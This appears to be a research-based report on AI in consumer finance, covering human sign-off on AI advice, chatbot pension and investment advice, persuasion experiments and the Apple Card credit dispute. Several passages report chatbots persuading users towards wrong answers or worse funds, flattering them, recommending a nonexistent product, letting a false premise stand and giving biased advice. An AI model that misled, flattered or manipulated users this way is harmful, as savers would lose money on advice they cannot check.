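The customer can also be the person who checks the AI. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict American students' maths ranks, a task Dietvorst and colleagues had used. Participants chose between estimates from an algorithm and from another person, knowing that both were equally accurate on average. Some had to accept the estimates unchanged, while others could adjust them freely.

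Participants who could not make changes chose the algorithm 66% of the time. The option to adjust raised this by 7 percentage points. It also raised people's confidence in their final predictions from 41 to 48 out of 100, but slightly increased the average error of those predictions, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

People were also poor at finding the estimates that most needed correction. They adjusted 60% of the estimates with large errors, compared with 64% of the rest, and made smaller adjustments to them. They had the same information as the algorithm and no feedback on earlier predictions, so a badly wrong estimate would not have looked unusual to them.

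People who adjust a model's predictions don't always make them worse. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict bicycle rentals. A model usually did better than the participants, but 68 people beat it, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Being able to adjust the predictions also made people more willing to use the model, while charts explaining how it worked had no clear effect. A firm may therefore find it hard to replace human involvement with a better explanation.

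### When a sign-off helps and when it harms

In both the bank and the Zurich experiment, human involvement made people more willing to accept an AI's output without making it more accurate. For a customer choosing whether to invest, the average financial effect of a sign-off that does not change the advice is

$$\text{gain} = d \times [\,q \times G - (1 - q) \times L\,]$$

Here *d* is the increase in the share of decisions that follow the advice, and *q* is how often the advice is right. *G* is what a customer gains by following good advice instead of doing the opposite, and *L* is what a customer loses by following bad advice.

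Suppose a banker's name makes customers 10 percentage points more likely to follow the advice, and that both *G* and *L* are €50. Adding the name then gains customers an average of €2 per decision if the advice is right 70% of the time, but loses them €1 if it is right only 40% of the time. The name is equally persuasive in both cases, and a customer who sees only the name can't tell which case applies.

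This is a practical problem because a firm could gain much of the benefit in acceptance without paying for a careful review. The bankers spent about 30 seconds on each answer, and the bank could give the same approved advice to thousands of customers. If the model later became less accurate, for example because a recession changed who defaults, the banker's name would encourage customers to rely too much on its advice.

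Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) reports that financial firms generally keep people involved in their uses of AI, although they are testing more autonomous systems. According to ezbob, a company that sells lending software, Mills argues that human involvement is a real control only if the firm can say what the person must do, what they see and when they can intervene.

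Even reviewers who make active decisions may not catch a system's faults. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment for the European Commission in which 1,411 banking and human resources professionals chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Some had help from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that took them into account. The researchers warned the professionals that relying on the second AI could lead them to discriminate.

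The professionals followed both systems about equally. The AI that considered gender and nationality shifted their choices against women and Italians. They also rejected a lot of useful advice. Most would have earned more by always following either AI, but on average they earned no more with AI than without it. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

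Human judgment may be more useful in cases that a model handles badly. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues from a case study of lending that people are indispensable when an application is ambiguous. A bank could send those cases to staff who have more time and information, instead of asking someone to approve every recommendation. It could also record the AI's advice, the reviewer's changes and the result to check whether the reviews improve accuracy.

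A banker's nominal sign-off could also damage trust once customers lose money. Participants in the German experiment made their final decisions without knowing how any of the loans had turned out, so their reactions to bad advice remain unknown. Vanguard's experience suggests that a good adviser can help keep clients after losses, but Vanguard's advisers spent about two hours a year with each client. A customer who loses money on a banker's recommendation and then learns that the banker spent 30 seconds on it might feel more betrayed than if the advice had come from AI alone.

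## Chatbot advice on pensions and investments

Savers can also ask a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT about their pension, without involving a bank or an adviser. In a survey by the British consumer group Which?, about one in six UK users of AI said they always or often relied on it for financial advice (UKTN, 2025). About half trusted information from chatbots to a great or reasonable extent, as did two-thirds of frequent users. These figures don't show how far people act on the advice, or whether they would notice if it was bad.

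### How far Korean savers followed an AI portfolio

Choi and colleagues recruited 400 employees in South Korea, aged 35 to 55, whose workplace pensions let them choose their own investments. Participants divided a hypothetical balance among eleven pension products after seeing a table of the products' past returns, risk grades and volatility. They then saw a portfolio that an AI system had built from the same table, and could revise their own. A computer simulated how each final portfolio would grow until the participant turned 60, and the result determined a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (up to about $22).

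The researchers had obtained two portfolios from OpenAI models in spring 2024. GPT-4 Turbo put half the balance in two risky products, while GPT-4o put 40% in the two safest. They showed each participant one of these portfolios, chosen at random, and gave half of the participants a short paragraph of reasons for it.

To measure how much the advice mattered, they placed every portfolio on a line from the cautious recommendation (0) to the aggressive one (1):

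$$\text{position} = \frac{(A - C) \cdot (P - C)}{(A - C) \cdot (A - C)}$$

*A*, *C* and *P* are lists of the eleven percentages in the aggressive, the cautious and the participant's portfolio. The dot means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding up the results. For example, a saver might start with the cautious portfolio and move 10% of her balance from the safest product to the one that GPT-4 Turbo favoured most. The aggressive portfolio holds 10 points less of the safest product than the cautious one and 25 points more of the favoured one, so the top of the fraction is (−10 × −10) + (25 × 10) = 350. The bottom is 1,350, which puts her at 0.26. Positions can also fall outside the line, and a saver with everything in the safest product would be at −0.44.

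Pass-through is the gap between the two groups' average final positions, after adjusting for where people started. It would be 1 if everyone had copied the advice and 0 if everyone had ignored it. The estimate was 0.37, with a plausible range of 0.30 to 0.43, so about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations ended up in people's portfolios. Because the recommendations were assigned at random, any changes people would have made anyway should cancel out.

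After receiving the AI's advice, 81% of participants revised their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the recommendation, covering about half the distance on average. Many also made changes that the AI had not suggested.

The advice changed how much risk people took. Those who saw the aggressive portfolio ended with about 14 percentage points more of their balance in high-risk products than the other group. Their expected return was 1.2 points a year higher, and their volatility was 2.1 points higher. The Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk, did not detectably differ. The two recommendations had similar ratios. Which one had the higher ratio depends on how closely the products' returns move together, and the table did not show this. Because all participants received advice, the experiment can't show whether it improved their portfolios.

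The paragraph of reasons made no detectable difference. Pass-through was 0.41 with reasons and 0.32 without, a gap that could be due to chance.

Some people may have resisted the advice because they overrated their own choices. About 27% thought their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but only 3% were right. Those who wrongly thought this moved 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for everyone else. However, the researchers asked about this after the final decision, so some participants may have been justifying their choice.

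No one in the experiment received advice from a human, so the results are not evidence of algorithm aversion or algorithm appreciation. The results differ from those of the German bank experiment, in which AI advice had almost no overall effect unless a banker approved it. The bank's customers had to invest in a loan or refuse it, while the Korean savers could compromise, which may have made the advice easier to accept.

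### Different advice for the same client

Newer models have replaced GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but the inconsistency that the experiment also revealed has persisted. Given the same table, the two models produced very different portfolios. Each model's answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same request 100 times. GPT-4 Turbo produced its most common portfolio 32 times, and GPT-4o only 16 times.

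*Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) describes a similar test of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. Researchers at Bond University in Australia presented each model with the same 1,000 invented clients five times and had it choose a portfolio for each client with 30%, 60% or 90% in shares. All three models relied mainly on the client's risk tolerance and time horizon, but they differed in how much risk they recommended overall and how they weighed the client's circumstances. Claude's recommendations also varied with the client's gender, and Gemini's were slightly more cautious for non-White clients than for otherwise identical White ones.

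In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They used an American survey that had asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, and 41% had chosen a different answer the second time. For 800 of these households, the researchers asked each model what share of the client's savings should be in stocks, once with the 2007 answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping every other fact the same.

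Among households whose answer had changed, the recommended share moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical request moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Some of the larger shift is reasonable, because people's attitudes to risk can change, especially during a financial crisis. But people also answer such questions differently for no lasting reason, and a client who hesitates between two answers cannot see how much the choice will affect the recommendation. Bakshi and colleagues do not argue that the models are worse than human advisers, who may also give one answer too much weight.

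The researchers tried a simple fix, adding a note that answers to the risk question were unreliable. Most models' advice then depended less on the answer, but clients who had refused to take any risk received advice to hold 22% in stocks on average, up from 4%.

Asking a clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, some clients had picked the wrong answer by mistake and corrected it when asked. The question cut the average unwanted change in their advice from 33.5 points to 1.9. The models still responded fully when a client confirmed that their attitude had changed. Real clients may reply less clearly than the scripted ones, but a chatbot can evidently improve its advice by asking the right question.

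Advice also depends on how users describe their situation. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues studied GPT-5.2's answers to prompts written by ordinary people. The model recommended larger shareholdings to men than to women. About two-thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and the rest because the model answered the same prompt differently when the gender label changed. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers estimate that such differences would leave women with about $50,000, or 4%, less wealth at age 60.

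### Sound principles and wrong details

The same study's findings on chatbot advice are fairly favourable overall. Choukhmane and colleagues found that following GPT-5.2's advice would move people towards what standard economic theory recommends: owning diversified share funds, holding fewer shares as they age and keeping larger emergency savings. GPT-5.2 is no longer OpenAI's newest model, but there is little reason to expect its successors to be worse at applying these general principles.

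Chatbots have done less well on specific rules and products. In a 2026 test, Which? put 15 common money questions to the free versions of five AI tools, and its experts marked the answers. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, followed by Copilot at 66%, Google's AI Overviews at 61%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity at 58%. These are average marks, so 58% doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong.

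The tools did well on questions with stable, widely published answers, such as how equity release works, but worse when the answer had changed recently or depended on the country. ChatGPT recommended a savings product that did not exist and sent users to a pensions service that had closed. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Several answers about travel insurance described American practice because the question had not mentioned the UK.

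Google objected that 15 questions were too few, and OpenAI said its own tests with search switched on gave different results. Which? did not name the model versions, so readers can't tell which of the tested models are now out of date. People who pay for a more capable model may also get better answers.

Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?* describes a 2025 Which? test in which researchers deliberately overstated the annual allowance for an ISA, a British tax-free savings account. They asked how to invest an allowance of £25,000, when the real limit was £20,000. ChatGPT did not correct the mistake and gave advice that could have led the user to break tax rules. The test covered 40 questions on several subjects, including health and travel. TechRound reports that Perplexity came first with 71%, although it shared last place in the later test on money. The questions in the two tests were too different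 to show whether any tool had improved or declined, but a good overall score is not much of a guide to accuracy on financial questions.

### Whether users notice bad advice

To test whether people can tell good financial advice from bad, researchers need a choice with a right answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) created one with two funds that tracked the same index but had different fees. One charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller share of the final balance.

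Suppose fund A charges €1 per purchase and 4% of the final balance, while fund B charges €4 and 1%. The table shows how much of each payment is left after both fees, before any growth.

| Payment | Fund A | Fund B |
|---|---|---|
| €50 | €47.04 | €45.54 |
| €200 | €191.04 | €194.04 |

Both funds follow the same index, so the one that leaves more money after fees is better whatever the market does. With these illustrative fees, fund A is better for payments below €100 and fund B for payments above €100. Few people would see this at a glance, so advice could be useful.

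Some participants could discuss their choice of fund with a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds. Compared with the group that got no advice, the share of people choosing the better fund was 23.6 percentage points higher when the chatbot promoted that fund and 29.3 points lower when it promoted the worse one. Many people evidently could not tell whether the chatbot was recommending the better fund.

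Other participants read that the chatbot came from their bank, which would profit if they chose the fund it promoted. They followed its advice about as much as participants who hadn't read this. In this experiment, people did not turn away from an algorithm because a particular company stood to gain from its advice, a possibility Kormylo's investment game had left open.

Human advisers who earned a commission also influenced people, but less than the bank's chatbot did. The chatbot raised the share of people choosing the better fund by 9.9 percentage points more than the advisers did when promoting that fund, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. Most of these advisers were ordinary participants. A smaller group who said they worked as financial advisers had more influence than the others, but less than the chatbot.

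### What happens when a chatbot is always wrong

A person may have no reason to suspect a single piece of bad advice, but might learn to distrust an adviser who is repeatedly wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* with questions about science, logic and probability. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions alone, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and answered those five again.

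The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it always gave some participants arguments for the right answer and others arguments for the wrong one. In some experiments, a third group got a mixture. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded how many people changed their answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others received no feedback.

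The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. The third, with 420 students, ended with one the participant had answered correctly and confidently, so the chatbot had to talk them out of a right answer. The table shows how many people it persuaded in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Feedback | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
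|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on a chatbot that had been wrong than on one that had not. Without feedback, they followed the two about equally, and the difference in the last row could be due to chance. Even with feedback, 61% of people still followed the chatbot on a question they were unsure about after it had made four mistakes in a row.

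In the second experiment, participants without feedback rated the chatbot that had always been wrong as making more mistakes than the one that had always been right (4.0 against 3.0 on a 7-point scale). They still followed its advice just as often.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Over all five conversations, GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time, while human advisers did so 65% of the time. Participants were not told which kind of adviser they had, so these results reflect how convincing the arguments were more than attitudes to AI. The human advisers were not experts and often had to defend an answer they did not believe.

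These experiments were a severe test because the researchers instructed the models to argue for false answers, whereas ordinary chatbots make mistakes only some of the time. The first three experiments used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has withdrawn, and newer models have replaced GPT-5 too. The questions were not about money, although savers also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

The results help explain why people reacted so strongly to errors in the 2015 forecasting studies, where those who watched the model also saw the true outcomes. When people don't see the outcomes, there is little to trigger algorithm aversion.

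### How tone affects trust

If users cannot judge a chatbot's advice, they may judge how the chatbot sounds. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Llama-3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Participants read about investors' needs and played those investors. They discussed four stocks with the model and then ranked them. The researchers scored each ranking against an expert's, giving 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse. Swapping two neighbouring stocks in a perfect ranking would lower the score to 0.8.

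In one study, 31 people used both an extroverted version of the model and a conscientious one. Their stock rankings scored higher on average with the conscientious version (0.26) than with the extroverted one (0.12). Yet they were more willing to use the extroverted version, with an average rating of 5.5 out of 7 compared with 4.9. It used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks of the stocks. People were also slightly more satisfied with it, though this difference could be due to chance. The difference in ranking scores is also uncertain because the study had so few participants.

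Another 29 people compared a generic version with one that used what it had learned about the investor. Their rankings scored 0.11 with the generic version and 0.31 with the personalised one. But when the personalised version had got most of the investor's preferences wrong, the score was −0.23, so it steered people towards the wrong stocks. Participants rated their trust in each version's competence at 5.7 out of 7.

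People don't always prefer a friendly tone, however. In *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) presented the same facts, figures and recommendations in three styles: the neutral, analytical style of an AI, the structured style of a financial planner and the informal style of an online forum. The 285 American participants rated the planner's style above the AI's on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to follow the advice. The forum style was easier to read than the AI's, but people did not trust it more.

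Most of these differences remained when the researchers removed the labels showing where the advice came from. A company could therefore make a chatbot seem more trustworthy by changing its style, without improving its advice. But the effects were modest (*d* between 0.20 and 0.47), and participants rated short texts without making any decisions.

Flattery may work in a similar way. Jones and colleagues found that people were more likely to change their answer when the chatbot had flattered them, even when the flattery came in its first message. They did not assign flattery at random, so they can't be sure that it caused the change.

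### When mistakes stay hidden

A chatbot's mistakes can be harder to notice in a conversation because the chatbot can respond to the user's doubts. In Jones and colleagues' third experiment, the chatbot persuaded 42% of people when they could discuss the question with it and 17% when it only stated an answer. The reasons given in the Korean experiment may have made little difference partly because savers received them as a fixed paragraph and could not get answers to their objections.

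Financial results are also poor feedback on the quality of advice. A saver who asks about a tax allowance may learn of a mistake from the tax office within months. But someone who invests too cautiously at 35 may not notice until retirement, and even then could blame the market. Signs that an adviser is unreliable may therefore appear too late to prevent overreliance.

Users may be more careful than this suggests. In the UK regulator's 2026 survey, most people who used AI for financial questions said they checked its answers elsewhere, although some held mistaken beliefs about their right to compensation. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, so their results for participants who got no feedback describe people who could not check the advice. People who do check get the kind of feedback that made participants more careful.

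How much it helps to check a chatbot's answer depends on the question and on where people look. The government's website would have corrected the mistaken £25,000 ISA allowance, but a second chatbot might not have, since Which? reports that both ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error. There is no official answer to look up when choosing a portfolio, and if a second chatbot recommends a different one, the user may not know which is better.

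Checking simple facts could make people trust a chatbot too much on harder questions. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot gave 24 participants four right answers, each confirmed by feedback, and then argued for a wrong one. It persuaded 96% of them. A saver who finds that a chatbot is right about the state pension and the ISA limit may likewise trust it to choose a portfolio, although those checks reveal little about how well it chooses investments.

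## The Apple Card complaint and AI decisions about credit

People who apply for credit have less choice than savers, who can ignore a chatbot or close a robo-advisor account, because the lender picks the system used to assess them. The best-known dispute over a credit decision made with such a system began in the United States in November 2019, three months after Apple and Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card. Apple designed and advertised the card, while Goldman set the credit policy and lent the money.

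### The complaint and the bank's answer

On 7 November, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's. In tweets reproduced in MacDailyNews' *Goldman Sachs faces probe for alleged gender discrimination with Apple Card algorithm* (2019), he said that the couple filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property together. He called the card sexist and blamed a "black box algorithm". Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak then reported a tenfold gap between his limit and his wife's. Telford (2019) reports in *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* that dozens of other people shared similar experiences.

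Jamie Heinemeier Hansson, the wife in the original complaint, objected as much to how the company had treated her as to her credit limit. In *About the Apple Card* (Heinemeier Hansson, 2019), she wrote that she had a higher credit score and a longer US credit history than her husband, and had never paid late. Customer service told her, "It's just the algorithm." Nobody gave her an explanation or a way to make her case. A manager who knew about the tweets then raised her limit to match her husband's, again without a real explanation. She felt guilty about the increase because she thought it showed that rich people nearly always get their way.

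Goldman replied that it did not take gender into account and that it assessed applicants individually, so two members of a family could receive very different decisions. The Apple Card did not let customers add a spouse as an authorised user. Couples who would normally have shared one card had to apply separately, which exposed differences they might otherwise never have noticed.

### What New York's regulator found

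New York's financial regulator opened an investigation within days of the complaint. US courts and regulators have recognised two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means intentionally using sex, race or another protected characteristic to make a decision. Disparate impact means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts a protected group at a disadvantage, without a justification based on creditworthiness.

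The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. The department examined data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants and found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank that issued the card could explain its decision about each person who had complained to the regulator, citing lawful factors such as income, debt and missed payments. Spouses who believed they shared their finances typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several cards and the other had just one.

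The regulator did criticise Goldman's customer service and lack of transparency. The bank had made customers wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms, but dropped this rule within days of the complaints. The regulator noted that the law required the bank to explain refusals, but not the credit limits it set. It also found that the bank had rushed the launch and seemed unprepared for customers who were surprised by their limits.

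In 2020, Apple and Goldman started a programme that gives some rejected applicants a list of steps towards approval. More than 70,000 people had enrolled by the time of the report, and nearly 5,000 had received a card. Apple's website also began to explain what data the bank used.

Later findings by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, support the criticism of the launch, though they concerned poor service and misleading information, not sex discrimination. A CFPB consent order (2024) shows that Apple could seek $25 million from Goldman for each 90-day delay that Goldman caused. The CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA* reports that the bank had to pay $19.8 million to customers and a $45 million penalty, while Apple had to pay a $25 million penalty. In *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra*, Chopra said the companies' failures had led to wrongful charges,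 mishandled disputes and damaged credit reports. Apple disputed the regulator's description of its conduct.

### How spouses can receive very different limits

A simple rule can produce a twentyfold gap in credit limits without using sex. Suppose a lender adds $6,000 to an applicant's limit for being named on a mortgage and $1,000 for each card in the applicant's name, then subtracts half of what the applicant owes on those cards. The couple below share a home and a bank account.

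| | First spouse | Second spouse |
|---|---|---|
| Named on the mortgage | Yes: +$6,000 | No: $0 |
| Cards in own name | Five: +$5,000 | One: +$1,000 |
| Card debt | $2,000: −$1,000 | $1,000: −$500 |
| Credit limit | $10,000 | $500 |

If the spouses swapped credit files, they would swap credit limits too. But because a married couple shares a home and much of their money, people who hear about their limits may assume that sex is the only important difference between them. The credit files that could show otherwise are private.

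People also hear about unrepresentative cases. Suppose 50,000 couples apply, and in 1% of them one spouse gets a limit at least ten times the other's. If husbands and wives are equally likely to get the lower limit, about 250 wives and 250 husbands have a striking story. If only the wives' stories spread, the public will see 250 apparent cases of sexism from a rule that treats men and women the same on average. *Apple Card's Outsourced Algorithm* (2019), a post on a software developer's blog, objected that Heinemeier Hansson was extrapolating from two data points that were not independent, and also said it was worth asking whether the algorithm was fair in aggregate.

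People had good reason to ask. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, American women typically needed a man to co-sign for credit. A rule that doesn't use sex as a factor can still disadvantage women if their credit files differ from men's. Suppose the limits in the table apply to 100 couples, and the husband has the stronger file in 60 of them. Husbands then get an average limit of $6,200 and wives get $4,300, about 30% less.

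Whether that gap is fair depends partly on whether people with weaker credit files default more often. If they do, the lender can defend the rule as a measure of risk. Otherwise, the rule denies credit to good customers, most of them women.

Credit records can also be misleading. According to the New York report, payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, do not usually report repaid loans to credit agencies, but unpaid ones often appear in borrowers' records. Borrowers can therefore damage their credit history by missing payments but gain little by making them. The regulator stressed that clearing Goldman did not prove that access to credit was equal.

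### What loan data show about bias

Researchers need data on many borrowers to tell whether a lender treats a group unfairly. In *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) used a feature of the US mortgage market to separate risk from other reasons for charging more. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy many mortgages and guarantee them against default. They charge lenders for this guarantee based on set risk categories, so a difference in interest rates between two borrowers in the same category should not reflect a difference in the lender's credit risk.

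Black and Latino borrowers still paid more than other borrowers with equivalent risk, at a total cost of over $450 million a year. Largely automated online lenders had about the same gaps as other lenders on mortgages sold to the two companies, and smaller gaps on some government-insured mortgages. An algorithm could maintain such a gap without data on anyone's race, for example by charging more to people who are unlikely to compare offers.

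Evidence on loan refusals is more favourable to lenders. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (2025), Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo found that differences in risk explained most of the racial gaps in mortgage denials. A gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, and at least some of that reflected risks missing from their data. This is compatible with the findings on prices, since a lender can be equally likely to approve similar borrowers and still charge some of them more.

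A more accurate model can also change who benefits. *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares a traditional statistical model of mortgage defaults with machine learning, which can find more complicated patterns. VoxEU reports that machine learning rated about 65% of White and Asian borrowers as less risky than the traditional model had, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. Fuster and colleagues estimate that approvals would probably rise in every group, but average loan prices could increase for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

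According to the summary in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026), the difference came mainly from the model's greater flexibility, not from its ability to infer borrowers' race. Removing variables that closely track race would therefore not necessarily prevent the unequal gains.

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence closer to the Apple Card complaint. It audited 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019 with no human involvement, and compared the lender's annual return on loans to different groups. A lender that prices loans correctly for risk should earn similar returns on each group. A higher return on one group suggests that the group paid too much for the risk it posed.

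The researchers did not have the lender's own risk scores, so they built two models from the same data. One ignored sex and race, as US law requires, and the other used them. The last two columns of the table show the changes the researchers expected if the lender switched to the second model.

| Borrowers | Lender's annual return | Change in approval rate (percentage points) | Change in interest rate (percentage points) |
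|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9.1% | +1.5 | Almost none |
| Men | 8.3% | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Black | 7.7% | −3 | +0.8 |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3–8.8% | About +1 | Almost none |

The model that ignored sex and race overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Suppose, for example, that among people with identical credit files, 8% of women and 10% of men default. If half of these borrowers are women, a model that doesn't use sex as an input will estimate a 9% default risk for everyone. The women are then charged for more risk than they pose, even though the model treats identical files identically.

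In the Apple Card investigation, New York's regulator compared the outcomes of women and men with similar credit characteristics. A model that ignores sex should pass that test, even if it systematically overestimates women's risk. Finding such an error requires data on who later repaid, and the regulator's report does not describe a test using such data. The report is good evidence that Goldman treated women and men with the same files alike, but weaker evidence that the files predicted repayment equally well for both groups.

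The audit was also limited to one platform and tested prices, not refusals. The platform had inferred borrowers' race from their surname and address, and their sex from their first name, because lenders generally cannot collect this information for personal loans. Coots and colleagues found that correcting the model would have made credit more expensive for Black borrowers and reduced their approvals, which doesn't fit a simple account in which algorithms harm every disadvantaged group.

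One alternative is to find new data that predict repayment better without using sex or race. Goldman tried this after the Apple Card launch by letting some applicants with little or no credit history share their record of buying Apple devices. It ended the programme because the data did not improve its predictions.

### What people want when a decision is about them

People judge an algorithm partly by what it decides about them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked online workers about an algorithm that would decide who qualified for better work. Workers rated it as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this affected their ratings more than being told that it was heavily biased against some groups.

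People may therefore not question a biased system if they get a good result, and may see a sound system as unfair if they get a bad one. Expectations probably matter too. Almost everyone who complained to New York's regulator after the tweets was surprised by the decision because they had found it easier to get credit before.

Having a human make the decision may do little to soften a refusal. In ten studies reported in *Thumbs Up or Down* (2022), Yalcin, Lim and colleagues found that people reacted more positively to an acceptance from a human than to one from an algorithm, but the difference was smaller for rejections. People can take credit for impressing a human, but they find it easy to blame either one for rejecting them.

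In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Yurrita, Draws and colleagues showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether the lender offered explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Explanations made people feel that the lender had informed them more fairly, and being able to contest the decision made the process seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect, but the application was imaginary, and participants might have cared more about who made the decision if they had needed the money.

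Most American borrowers say they want a human involved in their loan. PwC (2026), a consultancy that advises lenders on AI, surveyed 4,100 people who had recently taken out a home or car loan or planned to. Three-quarters preferred a person to handle or take part in final approval and closing, and only 3% wanted AI to lead every task with humans optional. The most common reasons to trust a lender that used AI were transparency about prices and terms (44%) and a clear explanation of how the lender used it (43%).

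The answers depended heavily on the question. Only 19% were comfortable with AI handling loan approval instead of a person, but when asked about using AI tools for approval, 49% were comfortable for car loans and 37% for home loans. PwC also reports that 74% of borrowers were concerned about AI in lending decisions, but that question went only to people who had used AI for a financial question in the past year, and it was about inaccurate or incomplete data, not discrimination. Bias ranked low among consumers' worries in the UK regulator's 2026 survey.

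The experiments and the survey may conflict less than they seem to. Borrowers may want a human because a human can answer questions and correct mistakes, which the Apple Card's customer service representatives could not do for Jamie Heinemeier Hansson. If so, a reviewer who only approves the algorithm's score would not give them what they want.

### Legal rights to an explanation and a human review

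Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. For decisions based on a contract or consent, the firm must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

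Many lenders use credit scores calculated by other companies, which left a possible gap in Article 22. In a German case, a lender refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 can therefore apply to a credit agency even when another company refuses the loan.

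In February 2025, the court clarified what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that people are entitled to an understandable account of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough. It suggested that a firm could explain how different data would have changed the result. In the Apple Card example above, the lender could tell the second spouse that being named on the mortgage would have raised the limit by $6,000.

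The EU's AI Act adds duties for companies that build or use credit-scoring systems, which it classifies as high-risk. Developers must check their data for bias and design the systems so that humans can oversee them. People affected by a decision can ask the lender to explain the AI system's role. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The UK loosened its version of Article 22 in February 2026, when new rules under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Firms can now make significant automated decisions in more circumstances, although tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as ethnicity and health. Firms must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, get human intervention and contest the result.

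US law requires lenders that refuse credit to give applicants the specific main reasons or tell them that they can request those reasons, but it gives applicants no general right to human review. Federal rules also count turning down a customer's application for a higher limit as a refusal. But a lender that approves someone for a low limit may not have to explain the limit, so many Apple Card customers got no explanation.

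In 2022, the CFPB issued guidance that lenders could not use the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists it among the documents the agency withdrew in May 2025. The law still requires lenders to give these reasons, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the agency did not question the content of the guidance it withdrew.

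### Whether these rights address the measured bias

An explanation and a review can help correct mistakes in credit decisions as well as make people feel better. The New York report cites a 2013 finding by the Federal Trade Commission that 5% of consumers had errors in their credit reports serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. Someone who learns that a missed payment led to a refusal can check whether they really missed it. They are much less likely to find an error if the lender tells them only that their score was too low.

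Individual rights are much less useful against the bias researchers have measured. On the platform Coots and colleagues audited, the lender's annual return was 0.8 percentage points higher on loans to women than on loans to men. For a $10,000 loan repaid over three years, that is roughly $130 in total. A woman could not detect such a difference by comparing her loan with her husband's, and a list of reasons such as "too few accounts" would not reveal it either.

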